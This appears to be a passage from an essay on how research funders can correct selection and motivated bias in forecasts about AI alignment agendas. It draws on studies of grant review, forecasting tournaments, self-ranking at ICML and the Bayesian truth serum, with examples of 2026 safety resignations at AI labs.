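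The other forecasts that have come due lean towards optimism, because none of the goals was clearly met early and several were met late or not at all. But some were targets or hopes, and people often set targets they have less than an even chance of meeting. Five deadlines from two people would be weak evidence even if they had all been predictions.

Researchers have revised their expectations in both directions. MIRI became more pessimistic, while Wentworth became slightly more optimistic and then much less optimistic. Leike had become more optimistic by 2023, was nervous in early 2025, and later was more optimistic than ever. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

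A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Someone who expects to say 40% next year should say 40% now. If nearly every researcher started with a high estimate and later lowered it, that would suggest the early estimates were too optimistic. In this small record, researchers working on abstract theory have mostly lowered their estimates, while those running experiments on current models have raised theirs. The experiments may have gone better than the theory. The experimenters also get good news more often, and some of it may not apply to superintelligence.

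Forecast dates are harder to interpret than probabilities because they tend to move later even when nobody is biased. Suppose that similar agendas take a median of eight years, with a standard deviation of one doubling. After four years, the fastest 16% have finished, and the median total time for the rest is about 9.2 years. Anyone who follows only unfinished agendas will therefore see the expected completion dates slip. Checking whether the original forecasts were too early requires counting the finished agendas as well.

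Famous failures distort the record in a similar way. Suppose researchers make 100 dated forecasts and meet half of them. If people write about half of the misses but only a tenth of the successes, a reader will find 25 misses and five successes and conclude that researchers miss 83% of their forecasts. OpenAI's target is well known partly because the team ended amid public resignations and a broken promise. A researcher who finished a modest project in March, as planned, would probably have published the result without mentioning the date.

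Wentworth's series suffers less from this problem because he has published an update near the end of every year since 2021, whether the year went well or badly. A reader of the 2022 update wrote that annual reflections of this kind had been "sorely lacking". They are still lacking, and a researcher who volunteers to list his missed targets every year may not be typical of the field.

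## Whether sceptics, outsiders and former members give better estimates

Insiders may be too hopeful because hopeful people joined, but selection also shapes the other groups a funder could ask. Outsiders never chose the agenda, sceptics have looked for its weaknesses, and former members know the work without depending on it. However, many outsiders stayed out because the agenda looked slow to them, many former members left because it disappointed them, and sceptics are by definition people who doubt it. A funder who stops consulting insiders may therefore go from estimates of when the agenda will succeed that are too early to ones that are too late.

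Asking several groups and averaging their answers seems safer, but the result depends on the weights. In the example of an agenda that truly needs 20 years, insiders' estimates average 7 years and everyone else's average 24. Giving the two groups equal weight on the doubling scale produces

$$20 \times 2^{(-1.53\,+\,0.29)/2} \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

which is still much too early. Weighting them by size, with insiders at 16% and the rest at 84%, brings the estimate back to 20.

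Equal weighting counts each insider about five times as heavily as anyone else. A survey that mainly invites people who have published on the agenda can give an even worse estimate. If insiders supply 80% of the answers, the pooled estimate falls to 9 years.

A funder would have to guess the weights for a real agenda, but a rough guess is good enough in this example. Guessing that everyone else outnumbers insiders by two to one gives an estimate of 16 years, and guessing ten to one gives 22.

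### When insiders know more

The calculation assumes that insiders and outsiders know equally much, which is rarely true. Let $\beta$ be the error that all members of a group share, and $\sigma$ the typical size of each member's own error, both in doublings. If a funder averages the estimates of $n$ members, the expected squared error is

$$\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose insiders understand the work well, so their individual errors are only half a doubling, but selection makes all their estimates one doubling too early. Outsiders have no shared error, but their individual errors are two doublings.

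| People asked | Insiders' squared error | Outsiders' squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.20 |

If a funder has time for only one conversation, an insider is the better choice. If the funder can average the answers from twenty conversations, outsiders are much better, because their errors mostly cancel while the insiders' shared error remains. Outsiders lose this advantage if they share an error too. For example, if they have all read the same critical essay and it makes their estimates one doubling too late, insiders are the better choice however many people the funder asks.

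The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a partial test of which group does better. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change and others superforecasters, who are mostly outsiders to the subjects they forecast. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

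| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results had been independent, the whole set would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four.

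The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

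In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would expect this if people who are hopeful about a field tend to go into it. It also means that a funder needs some idea of how fast the technology will move before deciding whether to trust the specialists.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, so much of each person's error was not shared with the others. Most participants seem to have made the same error about AI, so taking the median couldn't correct it. Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. An alignment agenda usually has no trend to extend, so a funder can't use that formula instead.

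Superforecasters are also unusual outsiders. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Good short-run forecasters in the tournament shared no particular view about long-run risks, so a strong record on benchmark scores doesn't show whom to trust about an agenda that may take 20 years.

Ordinary outsiders may never have thought about the agenda. In interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviewer asked 58 of them whether the conversation had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said it had. The interviewer tended to skip this question with people who seemed immovable, so the true share is probably lower. Still, if one conversation can change an outsider's view, that view was probably based on little knowledge.

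### Reviewers who work nearby

Many people know an agenda's field well without working on the agenda. Research funders rely on them as reviewers and have kept records that show how well these reviewers judge.

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Leading scientists are cited more and may also write better applications, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. These applicants differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

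Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already and often publish it even if they don't get the grant. So she matched each application to papers the same scientist published on the topic within about a year of the review, and counted the citations those papers later received.

In this 2013 draft, each extra permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 3%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. In a guide for applicants, one reviewer had described the attitude behind such favouritism as the belief that anyone outside the reviewer's own speciality was "not doing interesting science". But the committees' scores also tracked quality over 50% more closely when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Li estimated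 that ignoring these connections would remove some bias but lower the quality of funded research by 2–3%.

The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), is more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. So excluding everyone with a connection to an agenda would probably make a funder's choices slightly worse. But citations are an imperfect guide, because they measure how useful other scientists found the work, and an agenda's papers can be cited for decades without the agenda reaching its goal.

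A personal connection can make someone want to help a researcher without adding much to their understanding of the project. Economists who studied China's National Natural Science Foundation found that researchers connected to a panel member were more likely to win grants, although their publications were of poorer quality.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They measured each reviewer's expertise by comparing the proposal's text with the reviewer's earlier publications, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Experts' scores predicted how projects turned out, but scores from reviewers with little expertise in the topic did not. When an expert ranked a proposal lower by a fifth of the full ranking, the project typically received 63% fewer citations.

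The experts' lowest scores were accurate, but many of the projects they rated highest did much less well than they had predicted. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own field, look for evidence that confirms their views, or deliberately promote work like theirs, but they did not test these explanations. The foundation chose reviewers partly for their expertise, and only funded projects had results to measure, so the estimates depend on statistical corrections for both. If the pattern is real, a funder should give more weight to an expert's low score than to a high one.

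In a randomized experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to research proposals that were closer to their own expertise. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 experienced researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

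Reviewers who had published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't. Boudreau and colleagues also used a finer measure of closeness, based on shared keywords, and found that the closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant. They think experts notice more of a proposal's problems, while its merits are plain to everyone. Ranking proposals by the closest reviewers' scores would have moved the average proposal by 32 places out of 150. Two random rankings would differ by about 50 places, so the choice of reviewer mattered a great deal, though some of the 32-place shift comes from the quirks of individual reviewers.

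If distant reviewers are all too generous because they can't see the same flaws, averaging many outsiders' estimates won't remove that shared error. But the experiment had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so the distant reviewers may have been about right and the close ones too severe.

Li and Boudreau's team measured different kinds of closeness, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether it helps or hurts an applicant. The NIH committees Li studied knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, so a reviewer could favour an ally. Li's close reviewers had also cited the applicant, so most of them presumably thought the applicant's work was worth using. Boudreau's team counted anyone who worked on similar topics as close, including people who might have thought the approach was wrong.

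In alignment, Li's close reviewers resemble people who already build on an agenda's results, while the close reviewers in the medical school experiment resemble people who work on a neighbouring agenda. People on a neighbouring agenda know enough to find flaws in the one they are judging and haven't chosen it themselves. They may compete with it for money, but Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that rivalry explained the low scores. They would have expected rivalry to produce a stronger reaction to the closest proposals, but scores changed smoothly with distance.

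All the reviewers in these studies assessed fairly small projects, and nobody asked them to predict a date. The evidence is therefore more useful for deciding whose ranking of several agendas to trust than whose forecast of, say, seven years.

### Sceptics

A public sceptic's doubt is weaker evidence than the same doubt from a reviewer, because the sceptic chose to speak, while the reviewer has to score whatever proposals arrive.

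Suppose that people who consider the 20-year agenda criticize it in public only if they expect it to take more than 40 years, and that these sceptics are all honest and know as much as the insiders do. The arithmetic that gave insiders an average of 7 years gives these sceptics an average of 58. If people write critiques only when they expect more than 80 years, the sceptics' average is 104.

Averaging the first group of sceptics with the insiders gives exactly 20 years, but only because the two groups' thresholds, 10 and 40 years, are equally far from the truth. Averaging the second group with the insiders gives 27 years. A funder who hears one insider and one sceptic debate and takes the midpoint of their estimates is relying on the same coincidence.

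Sceptics also have a public position to defend, and they may have too much influence on anyone who hears both sides. The 369 evaluators in a set of grant-review experiments were more likely to reduce a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones.

A sceptic's reasons are often more useful than their numerical estimate, because other people can check the reasons. Suppose a critic of an interpretability method points out that its developers have tried it only on flaws they planted themselves. Anyone can read the papers to see whether this is true, and if it is, it matters just as much when the critic is envious or works for a rival. Readers can't check an estimate like "60 years" in this way, so its value depends on how reliable the sceptic is.

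In the 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus criticised particular methods and assumptions in AI, which researchers could have examined one by one. His general conclusion that AI was far off would, by itself, have been little help in deciding where to put research money.

A sceptic's reasons can still mislead when taken together. A sceptic who lists eight objections has no duty to list the favourable results as well, and any ambitious agenda will have eight flaws. The number of objections is therefore poor evidence against the agenda. A reader learns more by asking whether any single objection would be enough to defeat the agenda, and how insiders respond to it.

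A sceptic's numerical estimate sometimes deserves attention too. If a funder pays someone to assess an agenda and will publish the result either way, the assessor's doubt hasn't been selected for in the way that volunteered criticism has. A sceptic's estimate is also more useful if it concerns something that will resolve soon. A forecast such as "There is a 10% chance that this method finds the hidden flaw in next year's test" can be checked against the result, and after a few dozen such forecasts, a funder could compare the sceptic's Brier score with the insiders'.

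### Former members

Former members have done the work, so they know about the failed experiments that were never published. They also have less to gain from the agenda's reputation. But the people who leave may be the disappointed ones, which would make their estimates too pessimistic.

The arithmetic suggests otherwise. In the earlier example of the 20-year agenda, insiders' estimates average 7 years. Suppose each insider, after some time on the job, forms a second, independent estimate that is as noisy as the first but not biased by selection. They average the two on the doubling scale and leave if the result is more than 10 years. About two thirds leave. The combined estimates average about 8 years among those who stay and about 14 or 15 among those who leave.

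Even though they left out of disappointment, the former members in this example are still too optimistic, because their group started out far too hopeful. But they are nearer the truth than the colleagues who stayed. The result would reverse if the agenda really needed only 7 years, because the insiders would have been right to begin with and the people who left would be those who happened to get misleadingly bad news.

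Researchers also leave an agenda for reasons that have little to do with its chances of success. When funders reject a proposal, scientists drop the line of research between a third and a half of the time, according to figures that Boudreau and colleagues cite. A funder that later surveys former members will partly be hearing from people it turned down. Some of them may still think the agenda is excellent, and others may have decided it was hopeless once they could no longer work on it.

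The best examples are researchers who drop an agenda but keep their jobs, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. They had little to gain from finding fault with a tool they had spent years on, and they gave a reason others could check.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly gave up its main 2017 research programme while continuing as an organization. Its leaders' loss of confidence in the programme is informative because they had seen the work from the inside. Their judgement that alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time is weaker evidence, because it covers agendas they had never worked on.

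Some people give up a line of work without being disappointed with the field. A survey of former members might include an optimist like Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who doubted that more speculative agendas were needed, which is different from doubting that they could succeed.

These few cases don't show whether former members forecast better than insiders, because none included a probability or a date that could be scored.

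Former members can also have something to gain. Someone who leaves one agenda to start another has a reason to say the first was failing, especially when applying for money. A former employee may have signed a contract that forbids criticizing the company, and may own shares in it, which give them another reason not to. Silence or mild praise from a former member is therefore hard to interpret.

### Leaving an employer

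The best-known departures of 2026 were from companies rather than from alignment agendas, so they are not evidence about those agendas. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

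According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he had no alignment agenda to give up. His complaint was about how companies behave under competition. He could be right about that even if interpretability research, for example, succeeds ahead of schedule.

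Coxon's finances make him a fairly credible witness on the subject he did address. He told Mills (2026), for Axios's *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he had criticized just as strongly. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secured. But giving up money shows only that Coxon meant what he said. He had been at Anthropic for four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so his warning was a forecast of what competitive pressure would do.

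David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes an essay he published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. In it, he blamed the company's culture and wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

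Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches. His account is evidence about whether a company would use a good alignment method if it had one, but it is little help in estimating how soon researchers will find one. Only estimates for the whole field depend on both questions. If companies skip checks when they are in a hurry, a method that works in the laboratory may still fail to prevent a disaster, which lowers the field's chances of success without changing the agenda's.

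Researchers can leave an employer without abandoning its research agenda. Jan Leike still supported the research when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so counting him as a former member would misrepresent his view of it.

People who resign also attract more attention than people who agree with them and stay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger took more of a risk with his employer than Coxon, who had already left, and he knows more about alignment research, so his view is better evidence of how well that research is going.

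A series of resignations does not show that insiders in general are losing hope, because contented employees have no reason to announce that they are content. One OpenAI employee also thinks that most colleagues who worried about extinction and left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. To learn whether opinion had changed, someone would have to ask the same questions of those who stayed and those who left, including people who left quietly for a better salary.

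### Who gets an invitation

Even when a survey tries to include several groups, its results depend on whom the organizers invite. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival, polled the people who were coming. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 34%, and the median was 25%. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

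Other samples give very different dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, the middle half of the answers about full automation of work ran from roughly 2045 to some time after 2120. The surveys were two years apart, during rapid AI progress, and their definitions differ, since the summit survey covered only the automation of more than 90% of jobs. But people who don't expect AGI until the next century have little reason to become leaders in AI safety, and they would be unlikely to be invited to the summit if they did.

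One AI safety researcher objected to how the organizers had presented the poll results. The researcher thought the organizers had invited people partly because those people shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The researcher guessed that the kind of people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject.

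An organizer replied that a meeting about existential risk will naturally attract people who take it seriously. The organizers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the memos but not to the one about the guest list, because people who answer independently may still have been chosen for their views.

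Knowing that a sample is selective doesn't show which way to correct it. Other commentators named several groups they thought were missing or thinly represented, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Including more of the academics would probably have lowered the average risk estimate, and including more of the other two groups would probably have raised it. Suppose the sample covers 30% of the field, as guessed. The average for the whole field would then be about 17% if everyone else put the risk at 10% on average, and about 45% if they put it at 50%.

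Who attends also affects how research agendas rank. Only 15% of the summit's respondents picked technical AI safety research when asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy were near the top. A meeting of interpretability researchers would almost certainly have produced a different order, and neither group is neutral about where the money should go.

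Surveys of expert opinion sometimes leave out the researchers whose work is being judged. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, who were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. Many of them criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The interviewer had approached several of its staff, but none were available. Anyone using these interviews to judge agent foundations would therefore hear from critics but from none of the institute's researchers.

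## Ways of asking that reduce or measure the bias

A funder who replaces insiders with sceptics or outsiders loses much of what insiders know. The funder could instead keep asking insiders but change the question, or repeat it under different conditions, so that their bias does less harm or can at least be detected.

### Rankings instead of levels

A researcher who adds 20 percentage points to the chances of all their own projects will still put those projects in the right order. Asking researchers to rank their projects therefore removes the effect of any optimism they apply equally to all their work, whether it comes from self-selection, motivated belief or motivated reporting. It doesn't remove a bias towards one favourite project.

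Researchers seem to know something about how their own papers compare with each other. The NeurIPS authors who overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance also ranked those papers, and Rastogi and colleagues found that the rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Random rankings would have disagreed about half the time.

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposes using authors' rankings of their own papers to correct reviewers' scores, which are often very noisy. The method, called the Isotonic Mechanism, changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking. For example, if an author ranks papers A, B and C from best to worst and reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3, the corrected scores are 6, 6 and 3.

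1. A has a lower score than B, which contradicts the author, so both get their average, 6.
2. C's score of 3 is below 6, which fits the ranking, so it stays the same.

The adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 3. If reviewers had given C a 6.5, that would have contradicted the ranking too, and each paper would have received the average of the three scores, about 6.2. The adjustment never changes the total, so an author can't use the ranking to raise all their scores at once.

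An author might still try to move points from one paper to another by ranking them falsely. Suppose reviewers give the author's three papers 7, 5 and 3, and the author privately agrees with that order. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while falsely ranking the second paper first changes them to 6, 6 and 3. If high scores are disproportionately valuable, perhaps because they win prizes, lying leaves the author worse off. For example, if a score's value is its square, the scores are worth a total of 83 under the honest ranking and 81 under the false one. But if the author cares only about acceptance, and the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, lying gets two papers accepted instead of one.

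Su proved that an honest ranking is the author's best choice under three conditions. Each extra point must be worth at least as much to the author as the one before, the author must know the true order, and reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for every paper. An author who is unsure of the order should generally still give their most accurate ranking.

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers, and told the authors that the rankings would not affect any decision. For each paper, they took one reviewer's score at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19–23%, depending on how they combined different authors'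 rankings.

Some of this gain may not depend on what authors know. Averaging two noisy scores cancels some of the reviewers' errors, so even a random ranking would improve accuracy if an author's papers differ by less than the reviewers' typical error. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the papers that authors ranked highest only 0.3 points more than the ones they ranked lowest.

Citations are better evidence that authors know something reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina et al., 2025) followed the same conference's papers for 16 months. Papers that their authors had ranked top received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked bottom. Grouping accepted papers by their authors' rankings gave averages of 27 and 14 citations, while grouping them by reviewers' final scores gave 26 and 18. Part of the difference between papers ranked top and bottom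 may come from authors promoting their favourites harder, although the result held up after adjustments for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online.

The ICML authors were also fairly realistic about their rankings. On average, they gave a 37% chance that their bottom-ranked paper would score at least as well as their top-ranked one, and this happened to 42% of them. Their error was far smaller than the NeurIPS authors' error about acceptance.

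Only 59% of the ICML authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted. For instance, a professor might move up the paper of a student who needs a job. The conference therefore chose a cautious use of the rankings for 2026, described in Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. A large difference between a paper's original and adjusted scores alerts the senior researchers who oversee its reviews. They can re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer, but they don't learn whether the authors thought the paper better or worse than the reviewers did.

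A funder could similarly ask a team to rank its next six projects by their chance of success. This would help the funder choose between them, but it wouldn't show when the agenda will succeed. Most researchers also have only one agenda to rank. In *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, Su (2022) proved that no informative question in his model can guarantee an honest answer from someone with a single item. Asking researchers to rank their agenda among other people's brings the bias back, because they will tend to rank their own too high.

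### When everyone rates every agenda

Researchers' ratings of other people's agendas can help to measure that bias. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each lead an agenda, and that each gives all three agendas a percentage chance of success:

| Rater | Ana's agenda | Ben's agenda | Chloe's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Chloe | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Ana rates her own agenda 20 points above her colleagues' average rating of it. The gap is 25 points for Ben and 15 for Chloe. But Ben rates everything generously and Chloe rates everything harshly, so the gaps alone don't show that Ben is the most biased.

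To allow for this, we can compare how two people rate a third person's agenda. Ana gives Ben's agenda 50 and Chloe gives it 40, so Ana is 10 points more generous than Chloe. Chloe gives Ana's agenda 30, so a colleague as generous as Ana would give it 40. Ana gives it 60, which leaves a gap of 20. If $r_{AB}$ is Ana's rating of Ben's agenda, and so on, the calculation is

$$\text{gap}_A = r_{AA} - (r_{CA} + r_{AB} - r_{CB}) = 60 - (30 + 50 - 40) = 20$$

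Using Ben instead of Chloe for the comparison gives the same answer. Real ratings would not agree so exactly, so it would make sense to average the two answers. The corrected gap is 10 for Ben and 30 for Chloe, so Chloe goes from looking the least biased to looking the most biased. The average gap is 20 with or without the correction, so the correction is unnecessary for measuring the group as a whole.

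The correction also exposes a researcher who marks down all rivals equally. If Ana took 10 points off both colleagues' agendas to make hers look better, her own gap would rise to 30 and theirs wouldn't change. Marking down only one rival would do more damage because it would also distort that rival's gap.

The gap combines bias from all three sources with anything that colleagues get wrong. Chloe may be too hopeful, or she may have seen an experiment succeed last week. Her colleagues also chose not to work on her agenda, so selection may have made them too pessimistic about it. In the earlier example of five equally good agendas, the gap was 41 points, but only 33 of those came from the insiders' optimism.

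Comparing researchers' ratings of their own agendas with their colleagues' ratings, across many agendas, helps a little to distinguish bias from private knowledge. Private news about an agenda should be bad about as often as good, so if nearly everyone rates their own agenda higher than their colleagues do, bias is a more likely explanation than knowledge. But researchers who get bad news may leave, and those who remain would then have better news than their colleagues realize.

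Chloe could check this more directly by showing her colleagues her unpublished results and asking them to rate her agenda again. If their ratings rise by 20 points, what she knew probably explains most of her 30-point gap, unless she showed them only the good results.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the truth

Suppose a funder asks researchers whether they privately expect their agenda to miss its stated date. Some will say no because a yes would look bad, and nobody can check. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that is meant to make honesty pay even so. For this question, it would work as follows:

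1. Each researcher answers yes or no.
2. Each also predicts what share of the group will say yes.
3. The organizers divide the actual share giving each answer by the average predicted share (a geometric mean). The logarithm of this ratio is the score for giving that answer.
4. They subtract a penalty for inaccurate predictions.

Suppose that 40% say yes when everyone had predicted 25%. The scores are then

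$$\text{yes: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.25} = 0.47 \qquad \text{no: } \ln\frac{0.60}{0.75} = -0.22$$

Under the standard formula, everyone also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. "Yes" earns more because it was more common than predicted, even though most people said no.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects to miss the date will guess that such doubts are fairly common, and that colleagues without doubts will underestimate how common they are. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than people predict, and expect to score best by admitting their doubts. By the same reasoning, a confident researcher should expect to score best by answering "no". The method works only if people expect others to answer honestly.

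The truth serum addresses only motivated reporting, because a researcher who is sincerely optimistic has no reason to change their answer, however wrong it is.

Prelec and two colleagues tried the method on academic psychologists in the United States. In an anonymous survey, 2,155 psychologists answered questions about ten questionable research practices. The team told one group that an algorithm would judge how truthful their answers were, and that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation to a charity of their choice. The control group heard only that the team would make a donation for each respondent. Some of the admission rates were:

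| Practice | Control group | Truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the first two differences met the team's strict standard for statistical significance. The increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents thought harder to defend, as we would expect if embarrassment had been holding people back. This pattern was weaker without the question on falsified data. The survey did not show the psychologists the scoring formula, though they got a link to the paper describing it. They may have been more candid simply because they thought an algorithm could catch them lying.

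Later tests have given mixed results. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized from lists where a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to know the made-up items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

But in *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) found that the truth serum lowered agreement with unpopular views, although they had predicted that it would lead more people to admit to them. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Agreement was about 23 points out of 50 with the truth serum and 25 in the control group. They concede that they may have misjudged which answers people would find embarrassing. An earlier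 preregistered study also found no benefit.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that he could not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak, partly because most of them are too complicated for respondents to understand. The methods also assume that respondents don't care how their answers are used. I think this is the most serious problem for estimates of research agendas, because a researcher hoping for a $500,000 grant does care, and a small bonus for honesty is unlikely to change what they say.

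A simpler method, reciprocal scoring, pays the members of a group according to how close their median estimate is to another group's. Lehmann describes a test with 1,284 people in which the organizers told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of superforecasters. These participants were significantly more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. But insiders have little reason to use an unpublished result that the other group doesn't know about. If the other group also consists of insiders, the method rewards people for matching their shared optimism.

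Lehmann recommends paying directly for accuracy whenever the outcome will become known, and even a small chance that a forecast will be checked can be enough. A funder could collect forecasts of 50 milestones, pick five at random after a year, and pay researchers according to their Brier scores on those five. This would discourage motivated reporting only if the payment was worth more to researchers than what they would gain from a hopeful forecast. It might also reduce motivated belief, but larger prizes had no clear effect on the debaters' bias.

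### Following people over time

A survey that follows everyone who seriously considers an agenda, from before they choose until after they leave, could help to separate selection from later changes in belief. Suppose their average estimates of its chance of success are:

| | Before choosing | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 60% | 75% |
| People who went elsewhere | 40% | 45% |

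The 20-point difference at the start must come from before people joined, so it measures selection, including selection of people who already knew more. Everyone then became more hopeful, perhaps because of published results, but the estimates of those who joined rose by 10 points more. Motivated belief could explain these extra 10 points, and so could what people learned on the job.

Estimates from people who have left can help separate the two explanations, because leavers keep their knowledge but lose much of their stake. If their estimates fall by 10 points within a year, without any bad news about the agenda, motivated belief is the likely cause. If the estimates don't fall, they may reflect something real the leavers learned on the job, or the bias may have outlasted the job, as it did for the mock prosecutors and defence lawyers. The most useful leavers are those whose contracts ended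 or who moved for family reasons, since people who left in disappointment would have become less hopeful anyway.

Motivated reporting could distort all these estimates. Job applicants have a reason to sound hopeful, so the employer shouldn't collect the answers. At each stage, the organizers could also compare anonymous answers with signed ones, again choosing at random who signs. Private codes would let the organizers follow anonymous respondents from year to year.

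People often join when they are unusually hopeful, which can hide the effect of commitment on their estimates. In the example of the 20-year agenda, the people who joined estimated 7 years on average. Suppose that half the variance in their errors came from passing influences, such as an exciting talk that week. A month later the same people would average about 12 years, although nothing about the agenda had changed. If commitment then brought their average back down to 7 over three years, comparing their first and last answers would show no change and miss the effect. Organizers could allow for this by asking everyone twice before they choose, to measure how much their estimates fluctuate.

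Asking people for a new estimate each time is better than asking how their views have changed, because they may misremember what they used to think. The NeurIPS survey asked authors how their views had changed after they saw their reviews. The definition of success also has to stay the same from one estimate to the next.

I don't know of anyone who has done this for an alignment agenda. It would take years, and perhaps only a dozen people join a given agenda each year, so several training programmes would have to combine their data.

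### Correcting estimates from past forecasts

If a researcher has made enough past forecasts, a funder can correct a new one without knowing what causes the bias. Suppose the researcher has finished four projects, which took 1, 2, 2 and 4 times as long as forecast. The geometric mean is 2, so the funder can read "7 years" as 14. Likewise, if events the researcher gave an 80% chance happened half the time, the funder can read 80% as 50%. This kind of correction would have greatly improved the clinical investigators' forecasts of when their trials would finish.

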